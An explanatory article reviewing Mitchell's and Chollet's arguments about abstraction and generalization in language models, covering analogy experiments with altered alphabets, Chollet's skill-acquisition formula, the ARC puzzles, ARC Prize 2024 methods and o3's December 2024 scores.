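# Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet on abstraction and generalization: does scaling language models miss them?

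## What do Mitchell and Krakauer say language models may lack?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. This first stage of training, called pretraining, gradually adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to improve its predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Scaling has worked so well that some researchers came to expect human-level intelligence from large enough networks and datasets, a view summed up in the slogan "Scale is all you need".

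Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has studied how people and machines make analogies for more than thirty years. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, built the ARC puzzles, which test the ability to find new rules from a few examples. Both have argued that training larger models on more text does not by itself produce the human ability to form abstractions and use them in new situations.

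An abstraction here is a concept or rule that leaves out the details of particular cases and so applies to new ones. Generalization is success on cases that differ from those in a system's training. Abstraction helps with generalization. For example, someone who has the concept of a successor can name what follows Tuesday, 7, or the third item on a list they have never seen.

### A divided field

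*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, PNAS, 2023) surveys a disagreement among AI researchers about whether LLMs understand language in any humanlike sense. David Krakauer is Mitchell's colleague at the Santa Fe Institute.

Researchers who credit the models with understanding rely mostly on performance. GPT-3 did surprisingly well on standard sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, often equalled or beat people on them. Conversation persuaded others, including one AI researcher who concluded that systems like Google's chatbot LaMDA "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". A more theoretical argument is that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, so a network could pick up a good deal of meaning from text alone.

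The opposing camp holds that text teaches a model the form of language but not what the language is about. People know what a tickle is because they have bodies, while an LLM can use the word but connect it only to other words. One scholar compares LLMs to libraries or encyclopedias rather than to intelligent agents. On this view, anyone who sees a mind in the fluent output has fallen for the Eliza effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot that convinced people it understood them.

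A 2022 survey asked researchers in natural-language processing whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". The 480 respondents were almost evenly split, with 51% agreeing and 49% disagreeing. Because the question was about what is possible in principle, the 49% were denying that any such model could understand language, which is a stronger claim than denying that GPT-3 understood English.

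### Why a high score may not settle it

Mitchell and Krakauer distrust test results mainly because of a case involving BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model from Google. BERT had to pick which of two statements was consistent with an argument. In one item, the argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choices were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT scored close to human level, but a research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the right answer. When the group altered the dataset to remove those correlations, BERT's performance dropped to roughly random guessing.

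BERT had found a shortcut, a surface pattern that lets a model answer a test's questions correctly without the concept the test is meant to measure. Mitchell and Krakauer have the same worry about larger models. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters can store correlations that no human test-taker would notice, so perhaps every test contains enough of them for a model to score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding.

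This extension is harder to assess than the BERT case, because if every test might contain a cue that nobody has found, no score can count in a model's favour. Mitchell and Krakauer also call for new kinds of benchmarks and for methods that examine a model's internal mechanisms. Researchers have since tried both on the kind of puzzle that Mitchell has worked on for most of her career.

Mitchell and Krakauer acknowledge that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition, but they say it involves concepts, which are internal mental models of things, situations, events and oneself. These models include knowledge of what causes what. People can use them to predict, draw analogies, reason about what would have happened otherwise, test guesses by intervening in the world, and explain the results to others. Mitchell and Krakauer add that good models are compact, as when astronomy moved from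 Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's short causal account in terms of gravity. Such understanding needs little data and few assumptions. They describe an LLM as the opposite extreme, a huge statistical model of how words go together.

Mitchell and Krakauer write that the abilities just listed are "precisely the abilities lacking in current AI systems", though they grant that ever larger LLMs had shown "limited sparks" of them. They are far more open on whether LLMs understand at all, so it is a mistake to cite the article as a flat denial. They ask whether LLMs might be building something like human concepts after all, and whether scaling makes those concepts better. They also ask whether a vast enough system of correlations might do everything that understanding does, and whether the correlations should then still be called "spurious". They propose that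 AI has probably produced new modes of understanding. They expected problems that depend on enormous quantities of recorded knowledge to favour LLMs, and problems with little data and strong causal mechanisms to favour people.

### Abstraction as analogy

Mitchell's research on analogy defines the understanding that models may lack more narrowly, so that experiments can test for it. In this research, having an abstract concept means being able to recognise the same relation in a situation made of different parts, which is also what making an analogy means. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a miniature world for studying this ability, and he and Mitchell built computer models that operated in it. In a typical puzzle from this world, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to decide what ijk changes to.

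Most people answer ijl. To get there, a solver has to describe the first change in a way that carries over to ijk. "Replace c with d" describes the change correctly, but ijk contains no c, so nothing would happen. "Replace the last letter with d" gives ijd, a legitimate answer that few people prefer. "Replace the last letter with its successor" gives ijl. This description carries over because it uses only a role (last) and a relation (successor), not the specific letters c and d.

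Now suppose the puzzle comes with a made-up alphabet in which l and t have swapped places, so that it runs ...i j k t m n... The change from abc to abd is the same as before, but the successor of k is now t, so the answer becomes ijt. A solver with a general concept of succession only has to look at the new order, while one that depends on having seen k before l many thousands of times will still answer ijl.

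### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

The experiments below tested models from 2022 to 2024. The scores are now out of date, but researchers still disagree about what they show.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a new set of letter-string puzzles. The puzzles covered six kinds of change, such as taking a successor, removing a doubled letter or sorting a jumbled string. Harder versions added what the researchers called generalizations, where for instance the second string ran backwards or came in pairs of letters. GPT-3 had no training on the task, and its odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times the students'. It also tended to do badly on the same kinds of puzzle as the students (a correlation of 0.7). Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason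 by analogy had emerged from training on text. They also reported that the students clearly beat GPT-3 at matching stories by their causal structure, and that GPT-3's letter-string scores fell when the wording of the prompt changed.

Critics asked whether GPT-3 had the concept of a successor or had only learned the familiar alphabet. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, had proposed a general test for such questions, the counterfactual task, which keeps the reasoning the same but changes the usual assumptions. Damian Hodel and Jevin West's *Response* (2023) applied this test to letter strings and found that GPT-3 did poorly with a synthetic alphabet, while people still did well.

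In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made the test systematic by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, with seven alphabets at each level, and adding two "alphabets" made of symbols. They gave the same simple puzzles to 136 people recruited online and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Across all alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. Human accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabets grew stranger, while the models' accuracy declined with the reordered letters and fell sharply with the symbols.

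Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the tests had measured the wrong thing. They argued that working in a shuffled alphabet requires a model to convert letters into positions, which takes precise counting, a known weakness of LLMs. So they let GPT-4 write and run code. Without any hint to do so, it usually used the code to look up each letter's position, then worked out the rule and applied it. With code it solved 70 of 120 puzzles, and its accuracy was not significantly different from that of about 200 human participants. Of the 50 errors it made with code, 46% fitted some other valid rule, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than the human participants.

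Lewis and Mitchell did not accept this. Nobody needs to know that p is the 21st letter of a strange alphabet to see which letter comes after it, and Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed the domain so that arithmetic would play no part. Lewis and Mitchell's control questions support them, since GPT-4 was right at least 99% of the time when asked directly for the next letter in a reordered alphabet. If a model can name the next letter but fails to use it in a puzzle, its trouble is something other than counting, at least when the puzzle involves a single step along the alphabet. Still, the code experiment showed that once the looking-up was taken care of, GPT-4 could find the rule and explain it correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was only reciting.

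The counting explanation does not account for one result in Lewis and Mitchell's follow-up, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). The study also used Webb and colleagues' digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with a pattern to complete. With the empty cell in its usual place, the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 72%. With the empty cell somewhere else, GPT-4 fell to 48% and people scored 77%, although GPT-4 could say where the gap was on all nine control trials. When the researchers replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4's score barely fell, which suggests that it was tracking the pattern and not particular numbers. On letter strings with one added generalization, human accuracy dropped to 36%, against 27% for GPT-4, so people had a large advantage only on the simplest of these puzzles.

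### Children, newer models and a look inside

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024), which Mitchell co-authored, bears on whether these puzzles are easy only for educated adults. The study tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four later LLMs on five short puzzles. Each puzzle appeared in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of keyboard symbols.

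| Share of puzzles correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models did better than the children in the familiar alphabet, though Claude 3.5 did so only narrowly, and all four did worse than the children on the symbols. In follow-up tests, the models could apply rules about repeating a character in every alphabet, since repetition does not depend on order. In the symbol list, they failed on rules that used the previous item or the item two places ahead. Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring symbols well in all three alphabets, but its analogies still got worse. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models do not transfer the concept of an alphabet, as an ordered sequence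 of any items, to new material the way people do.

Two details limit how far this counts against scaling. Larger models did markedly better than smaller ones on the symbols, so size helped, though it had not closed the gap. The researchers also capped each answer at ten tokens, too few to write out intermediate steps. Lewis and Mitchell likewise used plain prompts and left out reasoning models, which are LLMs trained further to write out long chains of steps before they answer. They did so because the original claim was about what models do without such help. This tests the 2022 claim fairly but doesn't show how the systems of 2026 would score.

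Mitchell and Krakauer also recommended looking at the models' mechanisms, and the newer findings there are more favorable to the models. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on an even simpler kind of rule. The model sees two triples of arbitrary tokens that follow either an ABA pattern (the third repeats the first) or an ABB pattern (the third repeats the second), and then has to complete another triple. It was right 95% of the time. Because the tokens are random, remembering which words go together can't help.

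To find out how the model did it, the researchers copied internal activity from one prompt into another. The same token played role A in one prompt and role B in the other, so they could distinguish representations of the role from representations of the token. They found three stages. Components in the early layers convert tokens into something like the variables A and B. Components in the middle layers predict which variable comes next, and components in later layers look up the token that currently fills that role. This is close to how a programmer uses variables, although nobody designed the model to work this way.

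*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) examines where such machinery comes from by training small networks from scratch on the same kind of puzzle. One experiment varied how many tokens appeared in only one role, A or B, during training. When every token had a fixed role, the networks scored nearly perfectly on new puzzles of the same sort. But swapping the internal representation of A for that of B hardly ever changed their answers, whereas it changed 98% of answers in networks trained with freely mixed roles. The networks trained on fixed roles had learned a shortcut, as BERT had. More varied data steered networks away from the shortcut, while the design of the network mattered little. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, going from two rules to ten raised the share of changed answers from 5% to 95%.

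Taylor Webb, the first author of the GPT-3 study, is also an author of both papers, so this work belongs to one side's research programme, much as the altered alphabets belong to Mitchell's. It is still good evidence for a partial yes to one of Mitchell and Krakauer's questions. Networks trained only to predict the next token can form and use abstract variables, and varied data, which a larger body of text tends to provide, helps them do so. However, the concept studied, sameness between positions, is very simple, and none of these experiments tests for the causal models that Mitchell and Krakauer consider central to human understanding.

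The idea of order seems harder for the models than sameness. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, define an abstraction as an internal representation that stays the same when the language or format of the input changes. According to Stevenson and colleagues, concepts such as "antonym" meet this definition, but "previous" and "next" do not. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar weakness in letter-string puzzles that use the ordinary alphabet. Given two worked examples, two open models solved most of the successor puzzles, but on predecessor puzzles one of them, from Google's Gemma family, got the changed letter right only 24% of the time. It always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

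## How does Chollet define intelligence, and how does ARC test it?

The altered alphabets kept GPT-4 from relying on sequences it had seen many times. Chollet had based a theory of testing on the same concern in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), published a year before GPT-3. He argues that a high score on a task known in advance doesn't show intelligence, and he proposes a definition of intelligence and a set of puzzles to test for it.

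### Buying skill

If a person plays chess at a high level, it is safe to call them intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it with a general ability that would also work on other things. Machines can reach the same level without such an ability. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess program but very little about human thought.

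Chollet says developers can increase a system's skill at a task in two ways, by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. His simplest illustration is a program that stores every situation it has encountered with the right action for it, and handles a new situation by using the action stored for the closest match. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game, but its ability to generalize would never improve.

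He thought the neural networks of 2019 worked in a similar way. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public getting to play against it, people well below champion level had found reliable ways to win.

Chollet would rather grade systems by how far they can go beyond what they have already met:

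| Level of generalization | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing new, since the program covers every case in advance | Playing tic-tac-toe from a complete list of positions |
| Local | New examples of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Many related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee | Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
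| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

Chollet put the deep-learning systems of 2019 at the local level of generalization. He also wanted test tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the program will get the puzzle right, but the engineer did the thinking. Chollet calls success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen "developer-aware generalization".

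### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. To make this exact, he borrows from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of bits $s$ by the length $H(s)$ of the shortest program that produces it. If the program also receives another string $r$ as input, the length is $H(s \mid r)$, which is small when $r$ already contains most of $s$.

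For a given task, let $S$ be the shortest program that solves it well enough, $R$ the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples, and $M$ the learning system before it starts on the task. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of the system is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\,\right]$$

The average runs over all the tasks $T$ in some chosen scope. The terms are:

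- $GD = \dfrac{H(S \mid R, M)}{H(S)}$, the generalization difficulty. This is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the untrained system and the simplest program that fits the training examples.
- $P = \dfrac{H(S) - H(S \mid M)}{H(S)}$, the priors. This is the share of the solution that the system contains from the start.
- $E = \dfrac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left[ H(S \mid M_t) - H(S \mid M_t, d_t) \right]$, the experience. Here $M_t$ is the system at step $t$ of its training and $d_t$ is the data it receives then. Each term in the sum is the amount of relevant information in that data that the system does not yet have.
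- $\theta_T$, the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$, the value of reaching it. For a measure of humanlike intelligence, tasks that matter to people would get high values.
- $p_C$, the probability of a curriculum $C$, which is the sequence of situations and feedback the system trains on. The sum includes only curricula that lead to a solution, so a system that learns a task only some of the time gets a lower value.

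Generalization difficulty is the least intuitive of these. Chollet gives the example of a program that has to label points on a line after seeing two examples, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits both is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The simplest program that fits past data can therefore leave out information needed to handle new cases.

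Two systems with the same score can differ in intelligence. In an invented example, both learn one task from the same three demonstrations and end up solving it perfectly. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and each system starts with 200 of those bits, so $P = 0.2$. The demonstrations provide another 300 bits. The simplest program that fits them, together with the untrained system, still lacks 500 bits of the solution, so $GD = 0.5$. The value, the skill level and the probability are all set to 1, and each pass through the demonstrations counts as one step.

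The fast learner absorbs all 300 bits in a single pass. Its experience is 0.3, and its intelligence on this task is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The slow learner absorbs only 30 bits per pass and needs ten passes. Each pass contains all the bits it has not yet absorbed, so the total is 300 + 270 + ... + 30 = 1,650 bits. Its experience is 1.65, and its intelligence is 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.65), or about 0.27. A third system, with the complete solution built in, would also get a perfect score, but its generalization difficulty would be zero because it has nothing left to learn, so its intelligence would be zero too.

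It is less clear how the formula applies to an LLM. If $M$ is the model after pretraining, then its training text counts as priors only so far as it helps with the task. Chollet says explicitly that irrelevant knowledge lowers a system's measured intelligence very little. So the formula does not imply that GPT-3 is unintelligent just because it was trained on an enormous amount of text. One would have to know how much of that text is relevant to the test.

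Nobody can calculate the formula's value exactly, because no general procedure exists for computing $H$. Chollet hopes for computable approximations and offers the formula mainly as a guide for research. He also acknowledges that the values $\omega_T$ are subjective, so two people who care about different tasks could rank the same systems differently. The main formula also ignores how much computation a system uses. A solver that tries a billion candidate answers gets the same value as one that finds the answer at once, provided they start with the same priors and learn from the same examples. Chollet says other versions of the definition could include computation, time, energy and risk.

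### The ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is Chollet's attempt to turn these ideas into a usable test. The 2019 version is now called ARC-AGI-1, since harder versions have followed. Each task has an average of 3.3 demonstrations, each pairing an input grid with an output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver must choose the output grid's size and fill in every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts.

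An ARC score is the share of tasks solved. ARC does not calculate generalization difficulty, priors or experience, and Chollet lists the lack of any measure of generalization as a weakness. Its design is instead meant to control these quantities. Giving only a handful of demonstrations limits experience, and keeping tasks hidden makes it hard for developers to prepare for them.

To control for priors, Chollet restricted the puzzles to core knowledge, the basic notions that people have at birth or acquire very early, according to a theory associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. These are objects, goals, counting (up to about ten) and simple geometry, such as symmetry or one shape being inside another. The puzzles don't use language. According to *ARC-AGI Series*, a guide from ARC Prize, which now runs the test, tasks in written English would put people who don't know the language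 at a disadvantage, along with any AI that had not trained on large amounts of text.

Anyone can download ARC's 400 training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, the benchmark also has 100 private tasks, which decide the competitions, and 100 semi-private tasks, which the organisers introduced in mid-2024 to test closed commercial models.

In one task in Chollet's paper, a red object moves towards a blue object until they touch. The grids below are invented but follow the same rule (R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell).

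```
Demonstration 1
R R . . . . B        . . . . R R B
R R . . . . B   ->   . . . . R R B

Demonstration 2
R R .        . . .
. . .        . . .
. . .   ->   R R .
B B .        B B .

Test input
B . . . R
B . . R R   ->   ?
```

The first step is to see two objects in each grid instead of a scatter of coloured cells. Comparing inputs with outputs then shows that the blue object stays where it is and the red one moves. "Red moves four cells to the right" fits the first demonstration but not the second, where red moves two cells down. "Red moves towards blue until they touch" fits both. In the test input, red is to the right of blue, so it has to move left, and after two cells it touches:

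```
B . R . .
B R R . .
```

The demonstrations don't quite settle the answer, because each red cell might slide separately until something stops it. That rule would give the same result in both demonstrations, but in the test the upper red cell would slide one cell further. People reject this rule because they expect a connected shape to move as a whole, which is one of the assumptions about objects on Chollet's list.

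### How well people do

Chollet had little evidence in 2019 that people can solve ARC. Three people with high IQs had tried the tasks, and each task was solved by at least one of them. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) collected much better data in *H-ARC*. They paid 1,729 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to try usually five randomly chosen tasks each. About ten people tried each task.

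| Average human accuracy | Training tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |

Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person, so nearly all are within human reach. But they are not easy for everyone, since about 17% of the people who tried evaluation tasks solved none of theirs. An earlier study found 83.8% accuracy, but it used only 40 of the training tasks.

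About a quarter of the participants in the evaluation group dropped out before finishing. Depending on how they would have done, the three-attempt average for the evaluation tasks is between 55.9% and 68.9%. Participants received $10 whether or not their answers were right, with a possible $1 bonus, so more motivated people might do better. LeGris and colleagues therefore treat the averages as typical of paid online workers rather than as a fixed measure of human ability.

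People also made better use of feedback. When they learned that their first answer was wrong and tried again, their accuracy on the evaluation tasks rose by about 25%. A second attempt raised the accuracy of a solver based on GPT-4o by only 9%.

### ARC Prize 2024

The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations to find one that reproduced the demonstrations. Variations on this method dominated for the next three years.

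In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize with more than $1 million in prizes. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) describe the rules and results in *ARC Prize 2024*. Entrants submitted programs that had up to 12 hours to solve the 100 private tasks on a modest machine with no internet access, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4o. The grand prize required a score of 85%, and winners had to publish their code. A separate public leaderboard used the semi-private tasks and allowed internet access and up to $10,000 of computation.

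Nobody reached 85%, but the best score on the private tasks rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI achieved that score but did not publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Both teams used test-time training, which briefly updates a model's weights on the examples from the task it is about to solve.

A typical version starts with a language model already trained on many artificial ARC-like puzzles. For each new task, the program makes many variants of the demonstrations by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping colours. It then hides one output at a time and trains the model to predict it from the remaining pairs. After this brief training, the model predicts the answer to the actual test. The program restores the original weights before the next task.

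In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (June 2024), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet discussed an early version by Jack Cole, a member of MindsAI. He objected that Cole's model had trained on millions of generated ARC tasks, while a five-year-old can do well on ARC without having seen anything like it. In his formula's terms, much of the score came from priors. But the updating impressed him, and he said that without it the model would have scored 1–2%.

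The other successful method was program search guided by a language model. The model reads the demonstrations and writes many short programs that might turn each input into its output. Running the programs shows which ones reproduce the demonstrations exactly, and the model can revise those that come close. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs per task and chose the final answers by majority vote. With two attempts per task, his method solved 42% of the public evaluation tasks in LeGris and colleagues' comparison. On the semi-private tasks, ARC Prize ranked a program-search method by Jeremy Berman first, ahead of a test-time-training entry from MIT and Cornell that scored 47.5%.

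A brute-force solver tries combinations of operations that its author picked, while in these methods a language model proposes programs that look plausible given the demonstrations. Each program can be tested by running it on the demonstrations, which isn't possible with a grid the model predicts directly. The test is only partial, since a program can fit every demonstration and still follow the wrong rule.

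Chollet and colleagues also acknowledged serious weaknesses in the test. The competitions had used the same 100 private tasks since 2020, and entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them. Teams could learn a little about the hidden tasks from each score and gradually tune their programs to them. Chollet had warned in 2019 that ARC might be open to "unintelligent shortcuts", and this proved true in 2020, when brute-force programs together solved 49% of the private tasks. It is therefore hard to say how much of the rise to 55.5% reflects better abstraction.

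### What the scores of plain language models showed

Language models without these additions did badly. Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, close to 0% for GPT-4, and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Scores on most other language benchmarks rose steeply over the same four years.

Chollet argues that an LLM stores a huge number of small programs picked up from human writing. A prompt retrieves the one that fits best, and the model applies it. He calls this "memorize, fetch, apply". Scaling adds more stored programs, which raises scores on any test whose solutions resemble something in the training data. Each ARC task needs a new combination, so a larger store helps very little. He told Patel that scaling increases a system's skill but "not its intelligence because skill is not intelligence".

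He also pointed out that the models did far worse than simple brute force, which he said could score up to 50%. That figure overstates brute force, because it matches the share of tasks that all the 2020 entries solved together. The best single entry solved about 20%.

Patel suggested that the models might be struggling with the format. People see coloured shapes, while an LLM gets rows of digits, which most people would also find hard to read. Chollet replied that the grids are small and that LLMs trained on some ARC tasks can solve slight variations of them, so they can evidently read the input. This is a reasonable answer for models trained on ARC tasks, but other models may still lose some accuracy because of the format. The 5% figure was also not typical of every model of its generation. LeGris and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a simple prompt and two attempts, solved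 20.7% of a sample of 150 public evaluation tasks, though this result isn't directly comparable with scores on the semi-private tasks.

Patel's other counterexample was Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate into a language with fewer than 200 speakers when given a grammar book and a dictionary, although the language was not in its training data. That looks like learning a new skill from little experience. How much intelligence it shows under Chollet's formula depends on how much of the solution the model already had from learning other languages, which is one of the quantities that nobody can compute.

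Greenblatt's result is the hardest to interpret. GPT-4o by itself scored 5% on the semi-private tasks, but Greenblatt solved 42% of the public ones by having it generate thousands of programs and testing them. Even allowing for the different task sets, pretraining had clearly given GPT-4o much of the knowledge it needed, but it lacked a way to search for new combinations of that knowledge and check them. Chollet had already said that LLMs have more than enough building blocks but can't recombine them for a new task.

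Many believers in scaling agreed that models would need to adapt while working on a problem, but according to Patel, they expected this to be a fairly simple addition to a large pretrained model. Chollet answered that this ability "is everything," not a technical detail. He said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the fly to tasks that were truly new to it. He doubted that an LLM would score 80% on ARC within a year. OpenAI's o3 passed that mark six months later.

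## What did o3's ARC score of December 2024 show?

OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize had tested it at two levels of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a question. The lower level stayed within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit.

| | Lower compute | Higher compute (about 172 times as much) |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private tasks solved | 75.7% | 87.5% |
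| Public evaluation tasks solved | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Samples (separate attempts) per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens used on the semi-private tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize later recalculated them using the price of a related model, o3-pro. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. o3 used an average of roughly 56,000 tokens per sample at both levels of computation, so the extra computation went to more attempts at each task rather than longer reasoning within an attempt.

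OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of ARC's public training tasks, or 300 puzzles. The rules allowed this, and OpenAI staff said the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 trained without them, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much they helped.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested in December. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize did not count the result because the model tended to return answers to easier tasks first. OpenAI confirmed that the released model had less test-time compute than the December version, had no direct training on ARC, could read images,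 and had extra tuning for chat and other products. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from the lower scores how much the ARC training or the test-time compute had contributed in December.

### Search, or more training?

Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's December report, called the result "a genuine breakthrough". He had argued that LLMs store many small programs but can't recombine them for a new task. He now wrote that OpenAI's reasoning models had fixed this. His view of pretraining did not change. He thought no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to these scores, and that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything".

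Chollet also denied that o3 was artificial general intelligence (AGI). Even with the higher compute, it failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find very easy. He says AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

OpenAI had published little about how o3 worked, and Chollet said he was speculating. He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, using a second model to rate how promising they are, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible moves in a board game. He pointed out that a plan written in English, unlike the programs in Greenblatt's method, can't be tested by running it on the demonstrations, so the second model may rate a bad plan highly.

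Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejected the search theory in *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024). The theory had looked plausible because, at the price of o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, the cost of $5,000 per task would buy about 80 million tokens, far more than a model could write in one answer. Lambert pointed out that 1,024 separate attempts would need about 78,000 tokens each, which is possible for a single long chain of reasoning. The system could then give the most common answer. He thought o3 was probably o1's method scaled up. The ARC scores he quoted from the months before o3 fit this view, rising from 21% for o1-preview to 32% for o1 and about 50% for o1 pro.

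OpenAI's statements support Lambert. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports that OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described the models as still "just" LLMs, improved by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, which strengthens the chains of reasoning that end in correct ones. McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to more of this training. When it released o3 publicly, OpenAI (2025) reported that reinforcement learning had shown the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining.

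It is publicly known that o3 is a language model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the December test used 6 or 1,024 samples per task. Majority voting is a reasonable inference from the sample counts. The tree search and the judging model are conjecture, as is Lambert's suggestion that o3 started from a larger pretrained model than o1.

If OpenAI's description is right, architecture was not everything. Chollet's narrower claim holds up better, since four years of scaling up pretraining had only raised the score from 0% to 5%, and the jump came after OpenAI added something else. But that addition also improved with scale, and it needed a large pretrained model. People who expected more computation to get language models past ARC were right about the outcome, even if much of the computation went into a different stage of training. Chollet may also be right about search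 in a looser sense, because within a single long chain of thought a model can try a rule, find that it fails on a demonstration and try another.

### Mitchell's questions

Mitchell responded the day after the announcement in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). She had liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need only a few demonstrations of each rule, little or no practice on such puzzles, and little computation. o3 had practised on 300 of the puzzles and used an enormous amount of computation. She had at first called this "brute-force compute" but withdrew the phrase because o3 generates plausible lines of reasoning rather than trying everything blindly.

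Mitchell's objection about computation is much stronger against the 87.5% score than against the 75.7% score, which took six attempts and 1.3 minutes per task. Her objection about practice is harder to judge without a test of a version of o3 that wasn't trained on ARC. But o3 trained on only 300 ARC puzzles, far fewer than the millions of generated ones used to train Jack Cole's solver, and the released model reached 53% with no direct training on ARC.

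Mitchell most wanted to know whether o3 had used the abstractions that ARC is meant to test. Her example was a DeepMind network that played the video game Breakout extremely well. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network's performance collapsed, so it had apparently never learned the concept of a paddle. She suggested testing o3 on variations of the same tasks and on the same concepts in other settings, and checking whether it could explain its answers in terms of the intended concepts.

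### Did earlier models fail at reading the grids?

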